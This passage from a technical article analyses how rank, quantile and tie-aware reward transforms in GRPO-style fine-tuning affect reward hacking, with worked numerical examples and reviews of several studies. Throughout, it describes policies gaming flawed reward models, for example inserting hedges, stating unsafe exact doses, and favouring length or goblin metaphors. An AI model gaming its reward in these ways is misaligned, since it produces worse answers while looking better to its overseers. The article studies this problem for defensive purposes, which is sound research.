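| | No errors | Bottom 90% reversed | Top 10% reversed | Top half reversed |
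|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order | 0% | 81% | 1% | 25% |
| True reward, $\beta = 1$ | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| True reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| True reward, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| True reward, $\beta = 0.001$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With heavy optimisation, a reward model that gets 81% of pairs wrong leads to a nearly perfect policy, because it orders the top tenth of responses correctly. A reward model that gets only 1% of pairs wrong does worse, because its errors are within the top tenth. The quality lost is small here, since even the worst response in the top tenth is better than 90% of all responses. A hack from the bottom of the quality range does far more damage, as in the best-of-N example.

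The experiments in *Chasing the Tail* use rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria checked by another language model. The reward, from 0 to 1, is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. The first rubrics agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1, on 66.2% of pairs of responses from a weaker model but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. These figures count ties as wrong, and two strong responses can easily meet the same criteria, so not all of the shortfall comes from pairs that the rubrics ranked in the opposite order.

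The win rates and benchmark scores of policies trained on these first rubrics peaked early and then dropped quickly, even though the reward was bounded. The researchers then refined the rubrics by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished pairs of very good responses from several strong models. Agreement on the stronger pairs rose to 47.9%, and the decline came much later in training. On healthcare prompts, the win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% to 34.4% in the main runs. Agreement on the weaker pairs also improved, though by less, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of errors at the top.

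Shang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by following the training process. In their setting, a response generally gains probability only if its reward is above the policy's current average. They therefore propose an accuracy measure that ignores mistakes about rejected responses below that average. When they trained four language models against 13 reward models, the new measure was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would give the best policy. But its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4, so where the errors fall explains only part of the outcome.

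Ranking changes which responses are above average, and therefore which errors matter. In the earlier group of eight scores, ranking moved three responses from below the average to above it. If one of those three is a bad response that the policy already produces often, ranking reinforces it. Shang and colleagues show that such a response can delay training for a long time, even when the reward model correctly scores the best response higher. If the three responses are good, the same change helps.

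### A better ranking can mean a worse policy

Ranking can also cause harm when the reward model is perfect. It keeps the order of single responses but can change which of two policies has the higher average score, as in the earlier example of a bad, a decent and an excellent response.

Suppose a model that gives medical advice acquires the habit of always stating an exact dose. On 90% of prompts, this improves the response slightly, from the 50th to the 60th percentile. On the other 10%, the patient has a condition that makes the usual dose dangerous, and the response falls to the bottom:

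| | Change on 90% of prompts | Change on 10% of prompts | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | +0.2 | −7 | −0.52 |
| Quantile reward | +0.10 | −0.50 | +0.04 |

An accurate raw score discourages the habit of stating the dose, while the quantile reward encourages it. The best policy under either reward would state the dose only when it is safe. But one network answers all the prompts, and until it learns to tell safe cases from unsafe ones, training on the quantile reward can strengthen the habit on every prompt.

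The reward scores in this example are all correct, so the error comes entirely from the transform. If policies can be any mixture of responses, the only transforms sure to avoid such reversals are those that multiply every score by the same positive number and may add a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. A transform that compresses large gaps, as ranking does, will reverse the order of some pair of policies.

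The reversal can also help when the reward model has exaggerated the large gap. Suppose a bold style lowers quality by 0.2 points on 90% of prompts and raises it by 0.5 points on the rest, for a true average loss of 0.13 points. If the reward model scores the rare improvement as 7 points, the average raw score rises by 0.52 and training adopts the style. If the same changes move responses down by 10 percentiles on most prompts and up by 50 on the rest, the average quantile reward falls by 0.04 and training correctly rejects the style.

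Standard GRPO rescales each prompt's scores separately, so it can lose the differences in gap size that matter in the dose example. Suppose half the responses in a group state an exact dose and nothing else differs. On a safe prompt, those responses get a z-score of +1 and the others get −1. On a dangerous prompt the signs switch, but the size is still 1, even though the quality gap is 7 points instead of 0.2. Since 90% of prompts are safe, standard GRPO also reinforces the habit of stating exact doses. Variants that don't divide by the standard deviation keep the difference between 0.2 and 7, and with accurate scores they would discourage the habit.

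## Small score differences that ranking turns into large ones

Ranking stretches small gaps between scores as well as shrinking large ones. In a group of eight, GOPO places neighbouring responses 0.57 apart whether their scores differ by 5 points or by 0.001. If all eight responses are equally good, their order reflects only errors in scoring near-ties, but the first still gets +2 and the last −2.

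Random errors in ranking nearly tied replies cancel out over many groups, but a small, consistent bias doesn't. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points to every reply that ends with an offer of further help, even though the offer doesn't improve the reply. If the replies in a group would otherwise score the same, every reply with the offer outranks every reply without it. Training on ranks then reinforces the offer as strongly as it would reinforce a hack that scored far above the other replies.

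How much the bias earns depends on how widely the scores vary for other reasons. If that variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a bias of $b$ lifts the average win rate of the replies with the offer above that of the rest by

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right) - \frac12,$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The table shows the gap in advantage that a bias of 0.01 creates in a large group where half the replies make the offer:

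| Spread of scores without the bias, $\sigma$ | Mean subtracted only | z-score | Standardised win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 1.73 |

The bias rarely changes a rank and has little effect when the scores vary widely. But when the scores are close together, it dominates the update under both z-scores and ranks. Its effect then stays small only in variants such as Dr. GRPO, which keep the scale of the scores.

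Rewards do sometimes consistently favour harmless habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score responses mentioning goblins or gremlins above other responses to the same problem. The habit then spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as particularly high, so this consistent bias may not have been small.

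### The "illusory advantage"

Near-ties are central to the case that Wang and colleagues make for Pref-GRPO. They point out that reward models often give almost the same score to similar images generated from one prompt. Standard GRPO then divides by a tiny standard deviation, which turns negligible gaps into large advantages. They call this the *illusory advantage* and consider it a root cause of reward hacking in image generation. With $\Delta r_i$ for a score's distance from the group mean and $\sigma_r$ for the group's standard deviation, their argument is that

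$$A_i = \frac{\Delta r_i}{\sigma_r} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \lVert \text{gradient} \rVert \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_r}.$$

The second statement doesn't hold, because $\sigma_r$ is the root-mean-square of the distances $\Delta r_i$ and can't shrink while they stay the same. The mean square of the z-scores is always 1, so close scores don't make the update larger than usual. The problem is that the update doesn't get smaller when the score differences become meaningless.

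*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Four images scoring 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 get advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. Four images scoring 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 get the same advantages, although the gaps between their scores are a tenth of the size and may be noise.

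Pref-GRPO tries to fix this by replacing the scores with win rates. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation is no longer tiny. Without ties, the win rates in a group of eight do have a standard deviation of 0.33, but converting close scores to win rates has already stretched the gaps between them. Pref-GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53 however close the original scores were. In the CLIPScore example, standardised win rates give both groups the same four advantages as z-scores do, so ranking without ties leaves the illusory advantage in place.

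When one near-tied response stands slightly apart from the rest, ranking gives it a less extreme value than a z-score does. If the scores in the earlier group of eight shrank to a thousandth of their size, the top response would lead by 0.0074 points and still get a z-score of +2.64, compared with a standardised win rate of only +1.53. However, ranking would also spread the other seven responses from −1.53 to +1.09 because of gaps of 0.0001.

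If the model that compares images for Pref-GRPO chose at random between equally good ones, the win rates would be closer to one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. Dividing by the standard deviation would then rescale them to have a standard deviation of one. Wang and colleagues saw less hacking when they trained on win rates, but the larger variance of the rewards cannot explain this, because the division cancels that variance.

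Sun and colleagues propose the opposite of ranking, which is to shrink small gaps further and enlarge big ones. They drop the division within each prompt's group and set

$$A_i = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma},$$

with $\gamma > 0$. To keep the updates at a reasonable size, they divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch of prompts, which leaves the differences between prompts intact. With $\gamma = 1$, the advantages in the widely spaced CLIPScore group would be 100 times as large as those in the closely spaced one. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt requested, their method scored 0.67 with the image model FLUX.1 Dev, compared with 0.54 for a standard GRPO method.

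This approach treats large score gaps as trustworthy, whereas ranking doesn't. If the top score of 9.0 in the earlier group of eight belongs to a hack, subtracting the mean gives it an advantage about 5 times as large in magnitude as the worst response's. With $\gamma = 1$, the ratio rises to 28, so a defence against near-tie errors can strengthen a hack whose score is an outlier.

### GOPO's larger updates

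Choi and colleagues present stretching small gaps as a benefit. Some other methods skip prompts whose responses all score about the same, but GOPO keeps these prompts to "amplify even small but reliable ordinal differences". The method has no way to check which differences are reliable, so it amplifies them all equally.

GOPO also makes larger updates than standard GRPO. Choi and colleagues split the reward part of the gradient into its expected value, given the advantages, and a random part $\xi$. If the contributions of different responses are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma_X^2$, then

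$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{G}\cdot\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 .$$

The method affects this formula only through the mean square of the advantages. For z-scores it is 1. GOPO's advantages are evenly spaced with a step of $4/(G-1)$, and the variance of $G$ evenly spaced values is the squared step times $(G^2-1)/12$, which gives

$$\left(\frac{4}{G-1}\right)^2\frac{G^2-1}{12} = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}.$$

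The ratio is 4 for groups of two, 2.22 for groups of four and 1.71 for groups of eight, and it approaches 1.33 as groups grow.

Choi and colleagues connect this ratio with faster drift from the starting model. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$, the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} F g,$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its weights. A gradient with 1.71 times the mean square thus moves the policy roughly 1.71 times as far in KL divergence per step, in line with the faster growth in their runs.

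The extra drift comes from using +2 and −2 as endpoints rather than from ranking itself, since standardised win rates have a mean square of exactly 1. Many optimisers, including Adam, also rescale gradients, so the main effect is that the reward has more weight relative to the KL penalty. When all the responses to a prompt are equally good, though, a larger update only moves the model further in response to noise or bias.

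### Giving equally good responses the same rank

An obvious repair is to let responses tie when the reward model cannot reliably separate them. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, develop this idea. They call a reward model *oversensitive* if it gives different scores to equally good responses, and they replace the usual accuracy figure with two measures. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response, in whole-number levels, and $\epsilon$ a tolerance below which a score gap counts as a tie. *Discriminative ability* is the chance that the better of two responses scores clearly higher:

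$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\big).$$

*Specificity* is the chance that two equally good responses get nearly equal scores:

$$S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", with six correct names and two incorrect ones. The reward model Skywork V1 gives five of the winners these scores: Novak Djokovic −1.3, Barbora Strýcová −1.7, Hsieh Su-wei −8.2, Juan Sebastián Cabal −15.4 and Robert Farah −19.3. The incorrect answers, Jack Sock and Martina Hingis, get −18.8 and −21.9. With a tolerance of 3 points, discriminative ability is 83.3% and specificity is 25%. Equally good answers can therefore score 18 points apart, and the model also wrongly ranks Farah below Sock.

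Viswanathan and colleagues show that a reward model can order every unequal pair correctly and still be oversensitive. Suppose a score equals the true quality level plus noise, and the noise is always less than half the distance between levels. The model then orders the levels perfectly but almost never gives two equally good responses the same score. If there are only two quality levels, a cut-off halfway between them fixes this by giving every good response 1 and every bad one 0, so both measures reach 100%. With the original scores and evenly distributed noise, the average of the two measures can't exceed 83%, whatever the tolerance.

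The cut-off has a cost when the noise is large enough to blur the levels. Under the paper's formulas for normal noise, the results for two quality levels are:

| Distance between levels, in standard deviations of the noise | Discriminative ability, strict order | Discriminative ability, cut-off | Specificity, cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

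A strict ranking never allows a tie, so its specificity is zero in both rows. Allowing ties does little harm when the reward model clearly separates good from bad, but a lot when it doesn't.

Nobody knows the right cut-offs in practice, so the method estimates them from the reward model's own uncertainty. It uses *Monte Carlo dropout*, which scores each response several times while switching off a small random part of the network. Viswanathan and colleagues use four passes and switch off 2% each time. The variation between passes gives a standard deviation for each score. Let $d$ be the gap between two responses' scores, and let $s$ be the square root of the sum of their two variances. If the errors are normal and independent, the probability that the scores really lie within $\Delta$ of each other is

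$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d + \Delta}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d - \Delta}{s}\right).$$

The algorithm groups responses into clusters in which this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair. It then ranks the clusters by average score and rewards each response with its cluster's rank, which makes this a rank transform with ties.

For Skywork V1, the paper sets $\Delta$ at 10 points and the threshold at 0.8. If the dropout variation were small, the seven Wimbledon answers above would form two clusters, with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh sharing the higher rank and Cabal and Farah sharing the lower one with the two incorrect names, Sock and Hingis. This would remove the false differences between the first three winners and Sock's false lead over Farah, but also Cabal's correct lead over Sock and Hingis.

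$\Delta$ is measured in points, so clustering reintroduces the dependence on scale that ranking removes. If another reward model ordered responses identically but doubled every gap, $\Delta$ would have to double from 10 to 20. Viswanathan and colleagues choose $\Delta$ and the threshold for each reward model using just 13 handwritten prompts, and their values of $\Delta$ range from 0.08 to 10.

They test the method on the questions with several equally correct answers in RewardBench 2. The table shows how four reward models change when clusters replace the raw scores. It counts gaps within 10% of a prompt's overall spread as ties. The last column is a stricter measure from the original benchmark, the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscores every incorrect one:

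| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | All correct answers on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

Specificity improves for every model, by 5 to 37 percentage points. The paper calls the loss of discriminative ability modest. That is fair for the two Skywork models but not for GRM, which loses 14 points. The stricter measure falls much further, because a prompt fails if even one correct answer ties with an incorrect one. The specificity gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain, because in a separate comparison of different numbers of dropout passes, the same four-pass setting gives only 43.6%, barely above the raw score's 42.4%.

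Two simpler methods in the same test help explain the gains. Averaging the scores from the dropout passes doesn't raise specificity, so the improvement comes from the ties rather than from less noisy scores. Splitting each set of responses at its median score creates many ties and raises specificity to about 60%, but it cuts discriminative ability to about 67%. The ties need to be between responses of equal quality, and a median split also ties many responses that differ in quality.

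### Training with ties

To test whether ties reduce hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known bias. Most of its training pairs compared a response that followed the instructions with one that didn't, with the same tone in both. The rest paired two equally correct responses and marked the hedged one, with words such as "possibly" and "maybe", as better. These hedging pairs made up 10% of one training mixture and 20% of the other. Hedging didn't help with the task, but it was probably easier to learn.

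Policies trained on the raw scores improved at following instructions and then got worse. The later decline was mild with 10% hedging pairs, but with 20% the policies hedged heavily and lost task performance. On a riddle whose answer is a casino, the policy trained on raw scores was inserting "possibly" throughout its reply by step 112. The policy trained on clusters had reached a plain answer by step 64 and gave the same reply at step 112. With 20% hedging pairs, policies trained on clusters still hedged somewhat more, but they kept their ability to follow instructions.

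Clipping, which pulled in the most extreme 20% of scores, worked well with the 90–10 mixture but failed badly with the 80–20 one. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping sacrificed the main reward when hedging carried more weight. Clipping may have shrunk the large gaps between success and failure while leaving the smaller gaps from hedging unchanged. If so, strict ranking could fail in the same way, because it also shrinks large gaps relative to small ones. The experiment didn't include a strict ranking, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from ties and how much from discarding the score gaps.

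They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four existing reward models, on 30,000 mathematics and instruction prompts and 30,000 ordinary chat prompts. They used GRPO with groups of eight, two strengths of KL penalty and three runs per setting. They tested the policies on two mathematics benchmarks and one instruction benchmark. Clustering beat raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they counted the other 14 as draws.

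Some of the large gains came from avoiding collapse. On the MATH benchmark, the untrained model scored 47.2. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, the policy trained on raw scores fell to 20.8, and clustering raised this to 45.1, slightly below the untrained model. With GRM and the weaker penalty, clustering raised the score from 39.5 to 45.9. With Skywork V2, the average dropped from 51.6 with raw scores to 33.4 with clustering, but this counted as a draw because the standard deviation was so large. One of the three clustering runs had failed by answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. Viswanathan and colleagues note that the same failure occurs with raw scores.

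Clustering increased the average running time by 15%. The training experiments cover only one policy model and one algorithm, and the theory assumes the noise is equally large at every quality level. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that coarser rewards may slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach. Most reward models are trained without dropout, so the variation between passes is only a rough estimate of their uncertainty.

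### Weighting comparisons by uncertainty

Clustering treats two responses as either tied or not. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each comparison a weight that falls gradually as uncertainty grows. Each response gets a range of possible rewards rather than a single score. The method compares predicted rewards with correct ones on a small labelled set, then makes the ranges wide enough to contain the correct reward about 90% of the time. It also adjusts for changes in the policy's responses during training.

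If $c_i$ is the midpoint of a response's range and $h_i$ is half its width, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac1G\sum_{j\neq i} \omega_{ij}\,(c_i - c_j), \qquad \omega_{ij} = \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight falls with uncertainty. If every range has zero width, all the weights are 1 and the formula reduces to the score minus the group mean, as in Dr. GRPO. Range-GRPO is not a rank transform, because it keeps the distances between midpoints. A small difference between midpoints therefore stays small, and uncertainty shrinks it further.

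The weights can also change the sign of an advantage. Lee and colleagues give an example with three responses:

| Response | True reward | Midpoint | Midpoint minus mean | Range-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.65 | +0.113 | +0.082 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.53 | −0.007 | +0.003 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.107 | −0.085 |

The range of response 1 is wide, so response 2's loss to it gets a weight of only 0.72. Response 2's win over response 3 gets a weight of 0.94. The win now outweighs the loss, so training makes response 2 more likely instead of less. A method that multiplies each response's advantage by a positive factor after it is computed can't do this, because it can't change the advantage's sign. Response 1 still has the largest advantage, although response 2 is better.

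In a small synthetic task, Range-GRPO chose the best candidate 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the best method that used one score per response. The results varied a lot over the three runs, with standard deviations of 7.7 and 14.1 points. In a larger experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a mathematics model on 1,024 labelled mathematics prompts and 1,024 unlabelled prompts from other subjects. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7% on mathematics tests and 56.6% on other tests, compared with 40.6% and 52.9% for the strongest competing method. Because these tests have checkable answers, they show that the weights help a policy learn from an unreliable judge, but not whether the weights prevent hacking over a long run against a reward model.

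### Confident ordering errors

Ties and uncertainty weights cannot remove an ordering error that the reward model makes confidently. Suppose a hack scores far above seven honest responses and its score hardly varies between dropout passes. Clustering then puts the hack alone in the top cluster. If the honest responses all share one cluster, the ties between them raise the hack's advantage under standard GRPO from +1.53 under strict ranking back to the limit of +2.65, a 73% increase.

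Range-GRPO has a similar limit. The response with the highest midpoint wins all its comparisons, so its advantage can't be negative, whatever the weights. A wide range can reduce that advantage and even place it below another response's, but this helps only if the method gives the unreliable score a wide range. The ranges are right about 90% of the time on average over all responses, but not necessarily for any particular kind of response, so a rare hack could fall entirely within the remaining 10%.

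Dropout is no better at revealing such a hack, because every pass uses the same trained network. If that network learned from its data to prefer hedged answers, switching off 2% of it is unlikely to remove the preference. Finding the error takes information from outside the reward model. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models for images and compares their ranks, since their scores are on different scales. It measures an image's uncertainty as its win rate within the batch under the reward model used for training, minus its average win rate under two others. It then applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. This can catch a hack that the training reward model consistently ranks first and the others rank low. If all three models overrate the same feature, however, their win rates agree and the method doesn't penalize the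 hack.

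## Evidence from language models

If ranking resists reward hacking, a policy trained on ranks should have more true quality than one trained on raw scores after the same amount of optimisation, and its lead should grow once the raw-score policy starts to exploit the reward model. Most experiments with language models measure something less specific, which is whether the ranked policy gives better responses overall. It can do so for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as larger updates. Five studies bear on the question:

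| Study | Reward | Main comparison | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balashankar and colleagues | Approximate quantile, trained with PPO | Raw scores | A larger reward model |
| Matrenok and colleagues | Quantile, trained on stored responses | Raw score differences and preference labels | AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark |
| Niu and colleagues | Group win rate | GRPO on raw scores | WritingBench, a writing benchmark |
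| Choi and colleagues | GOPO's ranks | GRPO on raw scores | GPT-5 |
| Fu and colleagues | Sigmoid | Raw and clipped scores | AlpacaEval 2.0 |

### Win rates at equal KL divergence

Balashankar and colleagues used two sets of human preferences between chatbot replies, one about helpfulness (44,000 training pairs) and one about harmlessness (42,000). For each set, they fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Google's PaLM-2 S and trained a policy of the same size against it with PPO. A larger reward model, based on PaLM-2 M, stood in for the true reward. They repeated the training with values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.09 and plotted each policy's win rate against the model it started from, as a function of its KL divergence from that model.

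A policy trained with the exponential transform beat the starting model 8–12% more often than a policy trained on raw scores did, comparing the best of four replies from each model. On harmlessness, judged by the worst of several replies, the gain was 4–9%. The plain quantile reward also gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than two other alignment methods.

These results come from the first version of the paper (December 2024), whose main runs used a shortcut instead of the full quantile lookup. The shortcut records only the median score of the reference responses to each prompt and sets

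$$\log \hat C(x,y) = \log r(x,y)\cdot\frac{\log 0.5}{\log r_{\text{median}}(x)}.$$

For scores between 0 and 1, the shortcut raises the raw score to whatever power maps the median to 0.5. If the median is 0.7, the power is 1.94, so scores of 0.90 and 0.99 become 0.81 and 0.98. A true quantile reward would give both the same value if they were higher than every score in the stored sample. The shortcut puts prompts on a common scale but keeps much of the spacing between scores, so the gains can't be attributed to discarding that spacing.

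Approximating the curve more closely by fixing two points instead of one improved the trade-off, but fixing ten points added little more. Estimating the median from more responses also helped, while using a single reference response per prompt brought no clear gain.

A win rate is a favourable measure for a quantile reward, because the average quantile *is* the win rate under the reward model that supplies the scores. Even with a perfect reward model, a policy trained on raw scores would do worse by this measure. Suppose the scores are normally distributed on every prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. The KL-penalised optimum for each reward then gives:

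| Reward | Win rate at an average KL divergence of 1.3 |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 80% |
| Raw scores, standardised for each prompt | 87% |
| Quantiles | 90% |

This example involves no reward hacking, yet quantiles lead raw scores by ten points. Most of the lead comes from treating prompts alike. With raw scores, most of the KL divergence goes to prompts where the scores happen to be widely spread, and standardising corrects that without any ranking. The experiments by Balashankar and colleagues fit this account. When they added a version of GRPO to the comparison, its standard win rate was comparable to their method's. Their method kept its lead when users draw four responses and keep the best, the situation they designed the exponential transform for.

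The plots would also be unlikely to reveal hacking because they show Pareto curves, which include only the runs that no other run beats on both win rate and KL divergence. A run whose policy moved further from its starting point and got worse would be left out. The judge may also miss some hacks because it was trained on the same kind of preference data as the reward model it was checking. If labellers favoured some empty mannerism, both models could have learned to favour it.

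### Group ranks at equal training steps

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with standard GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each step used 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and ordinary chat, and open reward models based on 8-billion-parameter networks scored the responses. GPT-5 compared the two policies' responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response that won on most criteria won the comparison.

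GOPO usually came out slightly ahead. Its win rate over GRPO at individual checkpoints ranged from 46% to 62%. Averaging the reported figures over three sampling temperatures gives:

| Model | Summaries, first half of training | Summaries, second half | Chat, first half | Chat, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 55% | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| 4B | 55% | 51% | 51% | 54% |
| 8B | 58% | 57% | 52% | 54% |

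A defence against reward hacking should help more later in training, when there is more hacking to prevent, but GOPO's results don't show this pattern. Its lead on chat grew slightly for the two larger models. On summaries, its lead with the 4B model shrank, and its win rate averaged 50% over the last three checkpoints. Differences of this size may well be noise, since the win rate on chat with the 8B model at the middle temperature went from 54% to 46% to 56% over three successive checkpoints.

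GOPO also gets more optimisation in this comparison, which matches the policies by training step. At any given step, the GOPO policy has moved further from its starting point, as expected from its larger advantages. Choi and colleagues do not include a GRPO run with advantages multiplied by 1.31, which would show how much of GOPO's lead comes from the extra optimisation.

The GOPO paper reports higher training and validation rewards for GOPO throughout, and presents this as an advantage. The result shows that using only the order of the scores, and not their size, is enough to raise their average. But these are proxy rewards, which also rise during reward hacking, so higher values are not evidence that GOPO resists it.

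A more useful comparison sits in the figure captions. For several runs, Choi and colleagues took the final GRPO policy and found the earlier GOPO policy that had reached the same validation reward, usually in about half as many steps. GPT-5 then compared the two:

| Model and task | GOPO step that matches GRPO's final reward | GOPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summaries | 250 | 52% |
| 4B, summaries | 125 | 50% |
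| 4B, chat | 175 | 52% |
| 8B, summaries | 100 | 52% |
| 8B, chat | 125 | 53% |

GOPO wins 50–53% of the time in this comparison, where both policies have earned the same proxy reward. If ranking made proxy reward a better sign of quality, GOPO should win clearly. Its advantage in these runs is therefore mostly speed, which saves computing time but is a different benefit from resisting reward hacking.

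It's also possible that neither method had started hacking. Choi and colleagues trained the 1.7B model for 500 steps and stopped the larger models once GOPO had reached the same KL divergence, after about half as many steps. Limiting KL divergence, which they describe as a budget for drift, is a sensible way to keep a run safe, but a test of a defence against hacking has to continue until the undefended policy gets worse. The reported win rates give no sign that GRPO reached that point.

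One test of GOPO uses IFEval, which gives models instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or staying within a word limit, so flattery cannot raise the score. The GOPO-trained 1.7B model reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints. But the comparison uses each method's best checkpoint, so it would not show a later decline in either run.

Niu and colleagues made a similar comparison on open-ended writing. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on scores from two open reward models, and then on the same scores converted to group win rates. The win rates improved results in most writing domains. They attribute this to the unstable range of raw scores, but standard GRPO already corrects for that within a group. The gain could come from limiting outliers or from widening the gaps between nearly tied scores, and a benchmark average doesn't show which.

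Their best writing results mostly came from also replacing the reward model. The new model compares several responses at once and outputs their order. This may correct some ordering errors, which no transform of the old scores could do. In its training data, correct responses always ranked above incorrect ones. When an ordinary reward model's order contradicted the known answers, a stronger language model supplied the order instead.

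On mathematics and logic problems, Niu and colleagues used a checker to rank correct answers above incorrect ones before using the ranks in training. They also limited how far a correct answer's advantage could fall and how far an incorrect answer's could rise. A wrong answer that appeals to the reward model can't outrank a correct one. The checker provides this protection, and the same rule would work with rewards that were not ranks.

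### Quantile rewards on stored responses

Matrenok and colleagues derived a method called *QRPO* from the quantile formula, and it can train on a fixed collection of responses. The formula for the optimum specifies how much more or less likely each response should become, and training minimises the squared error between the policy's actual change and that target. They applied QRPO to one Llama model with 8 billion parameters and one Mistral model with 7 billion, using two collections of chat prompts and scores from the reward model ArmoRM.

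They compared QRPO with three other methods. *REBEL* also minimises a squared error, but its target is the difference between two responses' raw scores. *DPO* and *SimPO* learn only from labels showing which of two responses is better, here supplied by the same reward model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after the benchmark's correction for length:

| Policy and prompts | QRPO | REBEL | DPO | SimPO |
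|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 44.0% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

REBEL is the closest method to a raw-score version of QRPO, although it also needs paired responses. QRPO does better on the judge's evaluation in all four rows, by 4 to 10 points. Its policies also have higher ArmoRM scores in every row, such as 0.1972 against 0.1937 for Llama on Magpie-Air. These results are consistent with QRPO simply optimising better. If REBEL did worse because it exploits faults in ArmoRM, its policies should have high ArmoRM scores for their quality.

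A programming experiment supports the same reading. The reward was the share of test cases that a solution to a LeetCode problem passed, so there were no errors from a learned reward model to resist. QRPO, which uses quantiles, reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, while REBEL, which uses raw score differences, reached 26.1%. DPO reached 30.2%, and the model before training had a pass rate of 20.9%.

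Training on stored responses also gives the policy less opportunity to hack the reward than PPO or GRPO. The responses came either from the original collections or from the model before reward training, and the reward model scored them in advance. If the policy later starts producing a new kind of response, the reward model never scores it, so training cannot reinforce it step by step. Selecting which policies to report removes more of the evidence, since Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models per method and report the best according to a validation set. This compares methods fairly at their best settings, but a badly over-optimised policy is unlikely to appear in the table.

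### Length bias

Length is a convenient test of hacking because it is easy to measure and reward models are known to favour it. Matrenok and colleagues looked for it by calculating the reward that each trained policy acts as if it were maximising:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

One analysis plotted how much more likely training had made each response against the response's length, standardised by the lengths of the reference responses to the same prompt. With DPO and SimPO, the increase in likelihood rose with length, so these policies had learned to favour longer responses. With QRPO and REBEL, it showed almost no trend.

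REBEL uses raw scores and did equally well, so the quantile transform can't be the reason. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the reward signal makes the difference. They think that converting ArmoRM's scores to preference labels loses the correction for length bias that its developers trained into it. A label that records which of two responses scored higher is a rank in a group of two, so on this account, discarding the score gaps brought the length bias back.

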